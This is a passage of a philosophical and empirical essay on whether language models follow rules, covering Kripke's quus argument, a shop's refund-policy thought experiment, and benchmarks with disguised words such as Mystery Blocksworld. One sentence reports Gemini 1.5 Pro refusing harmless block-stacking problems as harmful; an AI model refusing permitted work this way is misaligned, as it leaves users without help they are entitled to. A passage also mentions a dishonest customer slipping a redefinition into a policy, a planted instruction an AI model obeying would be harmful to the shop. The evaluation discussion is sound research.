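Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, offers a "sceptical solution". He accepts that no fact about Jones makes her mean addition, but holds that other people are entitled to say she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and her mistakes look like mistakes in adding. Knowing this about people is useful, because someone who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does. But Kripke thinks it makes no sense to ask which rule a person follows if we consider her in isolation.

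The community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask whether everyone meant quus. Kripke isn't vulnerable to this in the obvious way, because he doesn't say that agreement makes 125 correct. Boghossian and others raise a more serious objection. Even if we say "Jones means addition" for some purpose other than stating a fact, that sentence must have correct and incorrect uses, and Kripke has just argued that nothing determines which uses are correct.

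John McDowell and Barry Stroud think we should never have accepted the sceptic's demand, because it rests on the mistaken assumption that whatever Jones has in mind needs interpreting before it can guide her. On their view, someone with the right training simply applies the rule. Child defends a version of this view with the rule "add 2". Asked why he writes 1002 after 1000, he can say that the rule requires it, and that this is doing the same as before. Asked why it counts as the same, he has no further reason to give. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object that, if so, nothing separates following a rule from conforming to it. Child replies that his reason for writing 1002 is still that the rule requires it, even though he soon runs out of reasons for thinking that it does.

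For Child, following a rule means treating it as a rule. A judge does this when she uses the statute book to decide a thief's sentence, but an anthropologist who uses the same book to learn how the country treats thieves does not. A chess player may be unable to state the rules, but she can tell you when a bishop move isn't allowed. By contrast, a parrot or a machine that recites "2, 4, 6" and eventually gets from 1000 to 1002 has no sense that 1004 would have been wrong.

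Child admits that he can't define rule-following without relying on the idea of a rule. Some philosophers go further and say that meaning addition is a basic kind of state that we can't explain in other terms. Kripke called this view desperate because it leaves the state completely mysterious. Colin McGinn complained that Kripke had never argued that meaning must reduce to something else, and Boghossian is sympathetic to the view for thoughts, though not for words. The view may well be true, but it is little help with machines, because it implies that a machine means addition if it is in the basic state but gives us no way to find out whether it is.

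In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit tries to explain more by imagining how creatures like us could come to follow rules. Animals can respond to patterns. A trainer can teach a pigeon to peck at triangular doors, and perhaps to say "troor" when it sees one, and we could build a simple robot that does the same. But neither attends to triangularity itself or tries to identify it correctly. Creatures that hunt together have to attend to kinds, because they need to agree on what to look for, such as a "tigroo". Yet if one of them calls an animal a tigroo and another doesn't, they may just walk away from each other.

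Teaching changes this, because a teacher and a learner assume that they are after the same pattern. When they disagree, they conclude that one of them has made a mistake, perhaps from being too far away to see the animal properly. They can check by asking others, and the one in the minority will usually give way. For Pettit, the majority's opinion is normally evidence about the animal, not what makes it a tigroo. This is an advantage over theories on which agreement makes an answer correct, because it explains how a whole group could be wrong. The sceptic can still ask which pattern the group is after in cases that nobody will ever reach. But Pettit does explain why Smith's 28 is a mistake, and his explanation depends on her learning from others.

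### Applying these views to language models

Diane Proudfoot drew three conditions for rule-following from Wittgenstein. A machine must act in a social environment that counts some behaviour as correct. It must have a history of training by example, reward and punishment. And it must attach normative weight to what it does, giving an answer because it is correct. Natarajan, in *Does Content Effect in LLMs Point to Genuine Reasoning?*, thinks language models meet the training condition and, to a limited extent, the social one. It is less clear that they meet the condition on normative weight. Models, like people, reason better when a rule is believable. For example, they do better with "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are smaller than seas" than with "If puddles are bigger than seas, then seas are smaller than puddles". One might take this as a sign that they give weight to what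 is true.

Natarajan argues against this with Medieval Chinchilla, an imaginary model trained on medieval texts. Its answers describe the Earth as flat (medieval scholars knew better, but this doesn't affect the argument), and Galileo's evidence doesn't change them. Even after an edit to make the model place the sun at the centre of the universe, its answers still describe the sun as revolving around the Earth. Natarajan concludes that models only reproduce their training data and can't attach normative weight to anything, even in principle, whereas Proudfoot had thought that the obstacles to building a rule-following machine were practical.

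This doesn't follow, because a monk who thought the sun went round the Earth could still follow the rule for addition. Treating 125 as the right answer doesn't require correct astronomy. And we can only find out how a model responds to new evidence by giving it some.

Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, start from Paul Horwich's theory that a word gets its meaning from an idealised law about when speakers accept sentences containing it. For instance, English speakers tend to accept "That's red" when they are looking at something red. Horwich says people follow such laws implicitly, without being able to state them. He also considered requiring that they sometimes correct themselves, though he wasn't sure this was necessary. Janović and Babič think training may build the laws for most words into a model, since its use of words closely matches the community's.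 But they say the model corrects itself only when a user prompts it to, which they think weakens the case that it follows rules. They expect that case to become harder to resist if models get sensors and bodies.

Janović and Babič's claim about self-correction fits a chatbot that answers immediately, but reasoning models often revise their steps before answering, without being asked. Janović and Babič also suggest that training corrects a model in advance, whereas a child who learns a norm also learns to react when others break it. Models can do something like this, for example when a teacher uses one to mark homework.

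Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, use quus to ask whether mathematicians could trust a model whose proofs had always been right. Its training covered finitely many cases, so it may have picked up a function that differs from addition only above some enormous number. Or it may treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1389 of a proof. Tanswell and Berg assume that the model follows no rule at all, not even a strange one. They argue that past success gives us only the kind of confidence we get from the Miller–Rabin test, which can make it as probable as we like that a number is prime without proving it.

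A human mathematician has also seen only finitely many sums, but Tanswell and Berg argue that a shared practice gives us reason to trust her. They say that we share a biology and a culture with her, and know from long experience that people rarely diverge in this way and are easy to correct when they do. Models, they say, already go wrong in ways we can't predict. This argument doesn't require them to settle what meaning is. They doubt that checking a model's proofs would make it as trustworthy. Human checkers get tired, and a model's errors can turn up anywhere in fluent prose. A model might also make mistakes when translating its proof into a formal language for a computer to check.

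The worry about computer checking looks weaker now. Tanswell and Berg give the classification of finite simple groups as one example of a proof too long for anyone to survey. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version, which AI agents had produced in 24 days under the direction of its staff. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step by its form, so the agents couldn't get an invalid step past it, whatever they "meant" by their symbols. People still have to check that the definitions and the final theorem match what mathematicians intended, but that is much less work than checking the whole proof. The worry remains stronger for the refund shop, which has no comparable checker for what counts as a "weapon".

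### Taking part or only reflecting

If training on people's writing and rankings makes a model's behaviour pattern-governed in Sellars's sense, the model starts where children do. It can also say that 1004 is wrong after 1000, explain why, and apply a correction to the next sum. In Child's example, a chess player shows that she is following the rules by making judgements like these. If such judgements are enough in her case, it is hard to see why they shouldn't be enough in the model's.

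The opposing answer is that people's writing contains their corrections as well as their sums, so a model can learn to repeat both, just as a parrot could learn to say "1004 is wrong." On this view, the model reflects the practice in more detail than Child's machine does, but it still isn't trying to get anything right. Developers can also retrain the model when they dislike its answers, while the model has little power to hold them to a rule.

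Pettit's account suggests looking at how the assistant responds to correction, since counting correct answers can't settle the question. His learners defer to others because they want to get the pattern right, not to keep the peace. Suppose the shop's assistant refuses the kettle refund, and the customer insists that day 41 falls within 30 days. If the assistant apologises and pays, it is treating the correction as pressure. If it refuses again, but changes its mind when she produces a receipt with a later purchase date, it is at least behaving as though there were a right answer that either of them could miss. That behaviour counts as taking part in a practice if taking part consists in what one does, but not if it requires understanding or a stake in the outcome.

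Managers, customers and courts already share a practice around the shop's policy, and they agree that day 41 comes after day 30. An experimenter can therefore mark the assistant's answer right or wrong without first deciding whether the assistant belongs to that practice. However, any finite set of right answers will also fit some quus-like policy.

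## What the positions predict and what an experiment can show

An experimenter can mark the assistant's answers right or wrong, but this tests only disagreements about behaviour. The man in Searle's room gives the same answers as a Chinese speaker, so Searle could accept that a machine without understanding might get full marks. Someone who thinks language models only repeat familiar patterns would expect some wrong answers, at least on questions that look unfamiliar.

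### Where the positions part

Four disagreements matter for experiments:

1. Whether competence should survive the loss of familiar words. If applying the refund policy is a matter of operating on symbols, "rolang" should serve as well as "refund". If the assistant relies on associations with the word "refund", it should do badly without it. Defenders of grounding can expect some loss too, because the reader can't use what she knows about refunds.
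2. Whether a stated meaning should beat a habitual one. For a formal system, "'refuse' means 'grant'" is one more premise. For a system of associations, it is a few extra words beside a strong cue. If rules live in practices, the line has force only because readers share a custom of letting definitions override ordinary usage, as lawyers do with contracts.
3. Whether verdicts should change when, and only when, the rule's content changes. Everyone expects this of a person who follows a rule. Searle and Müller deny that it is enough, since a machine could do it without understanding anything.
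4. Whether applying a rule to the world needs more than text. Harnad says it needs the ability to recognise and handle things. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that text and the right human feedback can ground a model's words, while Piantadosi and Hill think many words can have meaning without reference.

### Predictions for the refund rule

The table compares three hypotheses about the assistant: that it responds to familiar wording, that it works out from the symbols what the policy requires, and that it also understands what the words are about.

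| Test | Surface association | Formal manipulation of stated content | Grounded understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated rule: "Blick rolangs requested after 30 days", with requests from days 12 and 41 | Guesses, because no familiar word triggers a refusal | Blicks only the rolang from day 41 | Blicks only the rolang from day 41, but may ask what a rolang is |
| Redefined word: "'refuse' means 'grant'", with a request from day 41 | Refuses | Grants | Grants, perhaps after asking whether the definition is a mistake |
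| Edited policy: 30 days becomes 60, with a request from day 41 | Still refuses | Stops refusing | Stops refusing |

The predictions for formal manipulation and grounded understanding differ only in the questions the assistant might ask, and it could have learned to ask those from text. The view that rules exist in practices has no column because it concerns what makes an answer correct. Its predictions are about how the assistant responds when somebody corrects it.

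A real system may combine habit with inference. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, offer a way to measure the mixture. They write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conditions under which the system must do the task. Here x is the customer's request, and w includes what "refuse" means. A general procedure should work about equally well when w changes, while a procedure tied to the usual conditions should do worse. Suppose the assistant gets 95% right with the usual meaning and 70% with the new one, where guessing would give 50%. The gap suggests that habit contributed to the higher score, and the 70% suggests that the assistant didn't rely on habit alone. Both inferences assume that the two versions are equally hard.

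### Obeying a definition by swapping words

Suppose the assistant reads that "refuse" means "grant" and correctly grants the refund from day 41. It could have done this in two steps:

1. Replace "refuse" with "grant" in the policy, which gives "Grant refunds requested after 30 days".
2. Apply the resulting sentence in the way it applies any other policy.

Replacing the redefined word requires only the shapes of the words, so a word processor can do it. Applying the resulting sentence may or may not involve grounding, but the assistant could already apply ordinary policies before anyone redefined a word. So we learn nothing new from the test about whether the assistant's words connect to the world.

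Some experiments explicitly instruct a model to treat one word as another. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tell a model that one word "should be interpreted as if it were the word" they name next. They use 870 ordered pairs of words, so that "mouse" stands in for "letter" in one test and "letter" for "mouse" in another, and compare the results with prompts that redefine nothing. This is a good test of whether the instruction affects the model, but a model could follow it perfectly even if its only information about mice was which words tend to appear near "mouse".

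A result supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more likely if the first is true. Suppose a grounded system and a purely formal one would each pass the redefinition test with probability 0.9, and a system of associations with probability 0.1. A pass then favours both grounding and formal manipulation over association by 9 to 1. It doesn't favour grounding over formal manipulation, because a pass is equally likely under either, and repeating the test with other words won't change that.

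Swapping words can also hide how the system did the rest of the task. Wu and colleagues imagine a model that has memorised a logic puzzle with premises about dogs. An experimenter changes "dogs" to "headphones" so that the premises are no longer true. The model could change the word back and recall the answer, without doing the reasoning the experimenter wanted to test.

This shortcut doesn't work for every change of meaning. Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a programming language identical to Python except that it counts the positions in a list from 1 instead of 0. A model can't translate a ThonPy program by subtracting 1 from every number in square brackets, because Python also uses brackets to look up entries in a dictionary, where the numbers aren't positions. The model has to work out what each pair of brackets is for. That makes ThonPy a better test of whether the model uses the stated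 content, but it doesn't test grounding, since a programmer could write an ordinary interpreter for ThonPy.

Experiments with text can still count against particular claims about grounding, such as Bender and Koller's prediction about the coconut catapult.

### What an obfuscated rule leaves undisguised

*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) describes a test with invented laws. One provision is "The term 'purentiable' means any packle or any amperseced". Another makes every purentiable an infarber. If Emma is a packle, she is a purentiable and therefore an infarber.

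The nouns are new, but a reader needs to know "means", "any" and "or" to answer correctly, and it helps to have seen a numbered statute before. The researchers also replaced the nouns with codes such as "m77", but this left the other words and the numbered format unchanged. A correct answer therefore shows that a model can use new nouns in a familiar kind of sentence.

A defender of the computational view can accept this, because a formal system needs some fixed operations, and "or" is a good candidate for one. A sceptic can reply that the training data contained many definitions of this form, and that the model learned a habitual response to the form as well as to the nouns. An experimenter could test this by redefining "or" as "and", so that Emma has to be both a packle and an amperseced to count. But an experimenter can't disguise every word at once, because nobody could follow "Blick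 rolangs zum dax tavs" without a glossary or examples, and a glossary has to use words the reader knows.

### Why a failure is hard to read

Suppose the assistant refuses the refund despite the new definition. The definition may have had no effect, but the assistant may also have refused because the definition was forty pages back or because it had to answer without reasoning first. Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers readily use this distinction to discount a model's successes but rarely to excuse its failures.

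A capable model can fail a test for several reasons. The test may demand an additional skill. For example, a model may give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", and still do badly when asked which sentence is better. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that such demands lower scores most in models with fewer parameters and less training data. The experimenter may also not let the model write out steps it needs. Or a habit may interfere with a sound procedure. For example, small networks trained on clock arithmetic can develop a general method for adding while answers they memorised earlier still cause errors.

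An assistant may also fail because it is unwilling to follow the rule. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may leave a mark it sees in a mirror because it doesn't care about the mark, even if it recognises itself. Similarly, an assistant trained to resist manipulation may disregard "In this document, 'refuse' means 'grant'" because it looks like something a dishonest customer might slip into a policy. To check for this, the experimenter can ask separately what the document requires and what the assistant will do. In a related check, Wu and colleagues ask a model which number comes after a given one in base 9 before they draw conclusions from its sums. If the model answers that 10 follows 8, its later mistakes are unlikely to come from missing the instruction to use base 9.

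A defender could explain away any failure with enough excuses, so the excuses need testing too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed an unseen planet, worked out where it should be, and found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, didn't exist. Similarly, if someone blames a failure on the length of the prompt, a shorter prompt should help.

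Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, shows that failing a task sometimes reflects a missing ability and sometimes doesn't. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to expect things to fall. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language. Nim learned some signs but not the grammar. Failure is much better evidence that an ability is missing when researchers have already removed the obvious obstacle.

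### What a finite number of answers can rule out

As in the quus example, no finite set of answers singles out one rule. Suppose customers can request a refund on any day from 1 to 365, and the assistant answers "refuse" or "pay" for each day. There are 2³⁶⁵ possible patterns of answers. If the assistant answers correctly for 20 different days, 2³⁴⁵ patterns still fit, including one that gives the wrong answer on all 345 remaining days.

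But those 20 answers have also excluded all but one pattern in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Laudan argues in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that although indefinitely many scientific theories fit any finite evidence, it doesn't follow that every theory fits it, or that those that do are equally reasonable. If you spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, I can't tell how many oranges you bought, but I know it was fewer than six.

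An experimenter should therefore decide which rival explanations to take seriously and choose test cases for which they predict different outcomes. The letter from day 45 about a request made on day 12 distinguishes the shop's rule from "refuse every letter that arrives after day 30", and a request made on day 30 distinguishes it from "refuse after four weeks".

Tests can't exclude a rule with an exception for day 213 unless they include day 213. We would ignore that possibility with a human clerk, but Tanswell and Berg doubt that our experience with people justifies ignoring it with a model. Random testing can at least show how common such exceptions are likely to be. If the assistant went wrong in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 300 random tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

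### Controls

A disguised rule needs a familiar version with the same structure for comparison, but a careless disguise can destroy that structure. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) disguised puzzles from a linguistics competition by swapping letters. In one puzzle, the Turkish ending for "without" is "-siz" after e or i, "-suz" after o or u, "-süz" after ö or ü, and "-sız" after a or ı. If the researchers had shuffled the vowels at random, solvers might have had no pattern to find. Instead, they kept each pair of vowels together and swapped whole pairs. They also checked whether models did worse only because the new spellings produced unhelpful tokens.

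Even a careful disguise may make a task harder for anyone, so the experiment needs a human baseline. Khouja and colleagues randomly gave 172 people an original or a disguised puzzle, and the disguise lowered scores by about six percentage points. A drop of that size in a model wouldn't show that it relies on habit more than people do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against requiring near-perfect scores from models while excusing people's mistakes as slips. People and models also need comparable instructions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a grammar experiment in which people received training and feedback and the models received neither. When another researcher gave models a few examples, the models did at least as well as people.

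Paraphrases show whether a result depends on the wording only if they keep the content the same. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, accuracy ranged from 52% to 77% depending on the phrasing of the question. The lower scores came from versions such as "Is Alexis a rolang because of section 1001(b)?" Alexis was always a rolang, and the test was whether that section made her one, so these versions may have made a "yes" more likely.

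Experiments also need edits that do change the content. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes one in which a request to keep data for 90 days complies with the original policy but breaks it when the limit is lowered to 30 days. Such edits are a weaker test when the request stays the same. For example, if the kettle request appears sometimes with "Refuse refunds requested after 30 days" and sometimes with "Allow refunds requested after 30 days", the assistant could get every answer right by looking for "refuse" or "allow" and ignoring the request.

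Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, avoid this by crossing two rules with two cases. For the shop, the rules could be "Refuse refunds requested after 30 days" and "Refuse refunds requested in the first 30 days", which a mattress seller might adopt so that customers try the mattress properly. The cases are requests made on day 12 and day 41. Each rule requires refusing one of the two requests, and each request is refused under one of the two rules. An assistant that reads only the rule, or only the request, will therefore get exactly two of the four answers right, while one that guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four. Sadhu and colleagues confirmed that a program that only counts words does no better than chance on their version. They also showed that a model can do much better than chance if it reasons step by step, so the task is possible.

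Finally, the experimenter has to check for memorised material. Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles and found that a model could still translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh, because it had already learned Welsh. They also used puzzles that the competition hadn't yet published online. The shop can run a similar check by sending the assistant the letter about the kettle without the policy.

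## Whether models can follow rules whose words have been disguised

The nonce word "rolang" comes from an invented law that Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme wrote for *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* Section 1001 of the law has three parts:

- (a) A rolang is any soultratessly or any parkinse.
- (b) A soultratessly is any oxideney or any chastiles.
- (c) A parkinse is any portle or any frestes.

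Alexis is a portle. Does section 1001(b) apply to her? Part (c) makes her a parkinse, and part (a) then makes her a rolang. Part (b) covers only oxideneys and chastiles, so the answer is no.

GPT-3 restated all three parts correctly, then concluded that section 1001(b) applied because Alexis was a portle. It correctly answered 78% of the questions about laws of this size, where guessing would give 50%. It did equally well when the laws used codes instead of invented words.

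On 9,000 questions with invented words, some of them about larger laws, GPT-3 made 2,272 errors, and in 2,204 of these it said that a provision applied when it didn't. The right answer to half the questions was "no", and GPT-3 got about half of those wrong, but it hardly ever missed a provision that did apply.

GPT-3 may have read "applicable" loosely, since section 1001(b) does belong to a law that covers Alexis. The researchers then added two solved questions about the same law to the prompt. Each solution compared a person only with the terms in the provision at issue. GPT-3 then got all 1,000 questions about the smallest laws right, and 81% of those about laws with thirteen definitions. So it could handle strange nouns after seeing solved examples. But we can't tell how much the strange nouns lowered its accuracy, because the researchers didn't test the same laws in ordinary words.

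### Blocks that attack and crave

Experiments on planning do include that comparison. In Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle, a hand moves blocks one at a time to build particular towers. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which gives new names to the four actions and the five kinds of fact:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
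|---|---|
| Pick up a block from the table | Attack |
| Put a block down on the table | Succumb |
| Stack a block on another | Overcome |
| Take a block off another | Feast |
| Nothing is on the block | Province |
| The block is on the table | Planet |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand is holding the block | Pain |
| One block is on another | Craves |

The disguise doesn't alter what each action requires or changes. Suppose the goal is that *a* craves *b*, and at the start province and planet are true of both objects, and harmony is true. To attack *a*, you need province *a*, planet *a* and harmony. All three are true, so you attack *a*, which makes them false and makes pain *a* true. To overcome *a* from *b*, you need pain *a* and province *b*. Both are true, so you overcome *a* from *b*, and now *a* craves *b*. In the undisguised version, these two actions put block *a* on block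 *b*.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) calls this renaming a "deceptive disguise". The name fits because "attack" and "pain" have meanings of their own, which could mislead a model, whereas a random string would only remove the help that "pick up" gives. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds 14 sets of names for the same puzzle, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by memorising the original set.

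Early language models did very badly on disguised problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary model solved 62.6% of the plain versions, but no ordinary model solved even 5% of the disguised ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt the disguised problems on the grounds that answering would be harmful. The problems were still about stacking blocks, so this refusal must have been a response to the words.

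The researchers also gave GPT-4 a key for translating the disguised names back. GPT-4 had solved about 35% of the problems when they were in plain words, and it could have used the key to restore that wording before solving them. With the key, it solved 10% of the disguised problems.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, which took it about twice as long. When Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, it solved 37.3%, but they also changed the format of the problems, so the strings may not account for the whole difference.

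### Newer models against specialised planners

A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting point to a goal. It only manipulates formal symbols, so renaming everything in a problem makes no difference to it. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with three such planners, including two winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

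They took eight kinds of puzzle from the competition and generated 45 new problems of each kind, so that no model could have seen the answers. Some problems had as many as 477 blocks. The models received the rules in a formal notation, two solved examples from other puzzles and a list of common mistakes, but had no access to other software. A separate program checked every plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all the actions, facts and objects.

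| System | Plain problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved | Disguised as a share of plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

These models are no longer the newest, but their results are enough to refute the claim that language models can't plan without familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many disguised problems as the best planner. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 disguised Blocksworld problems but only 35 plain ones. The drops for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are too large to dismiss as chance.

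Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote substantially more reasoning on disguised problems than on plain ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Corrêa and colleagues read this reasoning to check whether the model had recognised the disguised puzzles. It consistently recognised four of the eight and never recognised the other four. For example, it identified Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid, from the rules, even though every name was a random string. A model that recognises Sokoban can draw on what people have written about solving it, so its success may come partly from memory.

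Recognition doesn't explain the results, however. On the four puzzles that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised, it solved 104 plain problems and 97 disguised ones. On the four it never recognised, it solved 141 plain problems and 134 disguised ones. In both groups, it solved seven fewer problems when the words were disguised. The model might have recognised a puzzle without writing this down, but then we would expect signs of it in at least a few of the 180 problems.

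A stronger disguise changes the task's description as well as the names. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, turned Blocksworld into a task about rewriting a graph, a network of points and links, with no towers to picture. Gemini 3 Pro still found the shortest possible plans, but it began to fail occasionally when the final tower needed about 90 blocks. In the ordinary version, it found the shortest plans for more than 100. Bohnet and colleagues point out that graph-rewriting tasks are much rarer in writing than Blocksworld, so the model may have done worse because it had less training on such tasks, as well as because the familiar words were gone.

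### Replacing the names a few at a time

It is possible to disguise a problem gradually. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave the model Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time with more of the action and fact names replaced by meaningless ones:

| Names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
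| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

A model might find a problem hard because of its structure, such as how many moves the shortest solution needs, or because the names are hard to interpret. Debnath and colleagues wanted to separate these two reasons. A decades-old formula estimates how much work a problem would take if no action ever undid anything, and its estimates ranked problems very well by the length of their shortest solution. Replacing the names changes neither this estimate nor the solution, so the model's drop in performance must come from the names.

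The model never refused. It produced more actions that were badly written or whose requirements weren't met. Some of these errors may have been only in notation, because an action counted as a failure if its name wasn't in the disguised rules, even if the move was right.

The percentages are rough because the test used only 40 problems. Plausible values range from 52% to 80% for the plain version and from 26% to 55% for the fully disguised one. Qwen 2.5-72B is also an older model without the training that reasoning models get, and it could write at most 2,048 tokens per problem. The result is good evidence that names can matter when nothing else changes, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much they would affect a current model's results.

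### Translating nonsense

Language models are also surprisingly good at making sense of disguised texts that come with no rules or glossary. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in ordinary passages with invented ones. They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "if", and endings such as "-ed", then asked models to translate the result into English.

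One passage explained that American federal law overrides state law. In the disguised version, when the two conflict, "the strith phlaint is whoaped and the sprarb phlaint is glorked". Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that the passage was about federal law overriding state law. But the original used labels on hearing aids as an example, and Gemini's translation used cigarettes. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas never saw a model recover the hearing aids, which suggests that the models were reconstructing the passage rather than recalling it. Gemini 3 Pro could recover the general rule even when "BLANK" replaced every content word.

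The models did less well on the details of less predictable texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the numbers in a new article about an American footballer to help identify the sport and a one-year deal for $12 million. But where the article called the player's earlier years mediocre, the translation described steady growth. In another passage, someone in the Netherlands asked whether a kind of bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned this into a question about the flavouring MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3 came close, producing a question about Dutch smoked beef.

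Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain this as pattern matching. "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything, but each added sentence rules out some possibilities, much as context lets us read a blurred word. They think pattern matching is also a central part of human intelligence, and don't think it makes the models' achievement less real.

Translating disguised text is nevertheless a different achievement from following a rule. The translator has to find the most probable original text, which requires knowing what people usually write. Suppose our shop disguises its policy as "Blick rolangs requested after 30 days". A model might correctly guess that this means "Refuse refunds requested after 30 days". But the mattress seller's policy might be "Grant refunds requested after 30 days", which could be disguised in exactly the same words. The best guess would then be wrong for one of the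 two shops. The model could identify the right policy only with a glossary or some other information about what "blick" requires.

In the planning problems, by contrast, the rules give all the information needed to find a solution. A model can use what it knows about Sokoban as a shortcut, but it doesn't have to guess what an action does.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also describe an in-between case, a text adventure game called *The Gostak* that is written almost entirely in invented words. When a player types something the game can't process, it replies that this isn't "a dape I recognise". After ten minutes of play, a model defined a "dape" as a recognised or valid command. Here the model could test its guesses, because the game accepted some commands and rejected others.

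### How people cope with unfamiliar rules

People can also learn to use a word without giving it a meaning. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), participants learned the invented verb "blorked" and had to extend a pattern from active sentences to passive ones. In the first experiment, 35 of 40 participants found no meaning for the verb. More people found one in a second experiment, but there was no evidence that this helped them.

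However, familiarity can help people a great deal when they reason with a rule. The classic demonstration is a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Participants choose which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

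You need D, because there might not be a 3 behind it, and 7, because there might be a D behind it. The 3 is irrelevant, since the rule allows any letter there. Most people choose D, but they choose 3 much more often than 7. Typically, fewer than 10% get the task right.

Now suppose each card stands for a person in a bar. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Many more people see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same.

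Everyone who fails the first version knows what a D and a 3 are, so the difficulty can't come from a lack of grounding. It also differs from the difficulty of an obfuscated rule, because here the words are familiar and only the connection between them is arbitrary.

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on new versions of the card task. Participants had to choose exactly two cards, and overall the people did no better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, but only on realistic rules. Large models generally did better than people, and they also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones. Some models did about as well on rules with nonsense nouns as on realistic rules. Having strong models reason step by step could improve their answers on both arbitrary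 and nonsense rules.

Familiarity can also mislead. "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is a valid argument (assuming there are canines), but its conclusion is absurd, and people tend to reject arguments like this. They are even more likely to accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured this content effect in models by averaging two differences in accuracy:

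content effect = ½ [(valid and believable − valid and unbelievable) + (invalid and unbelievable − invalid and believable)]

When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it correctly judged 100% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 60.9% of those with unbelievable ones. Among invalid arguments, it correctly judged 98.0% of those with unbelievable conclusions and 67.5% of those with believable ones. Its content effect, the average of the two gaps (39.1 and 30.5 points), was about 35 percentage points. When it reasoned step by step first, the effect fell to about 10 points. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model, the effect fell from 21 points to 1.

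So a model may judge by believability when it answers immediately and mostly by logic when it can work through the problem first. But *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), which tested 14 models in various ways, found a significant belief bias in most of them.

### Recent models and the card task

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) repeated the card task with newer models. It compared arbitrary rules with deontic rules, which state what someone must or must not do, such as a rule that a nurse must wear gloves if there is a spill of blood. All nine models did better on the deontic rules. For example, gpt-oss-120b got 100% of these right but only 70% of the arbitrary ones, and Qwen3-32B got 99% and 60%.

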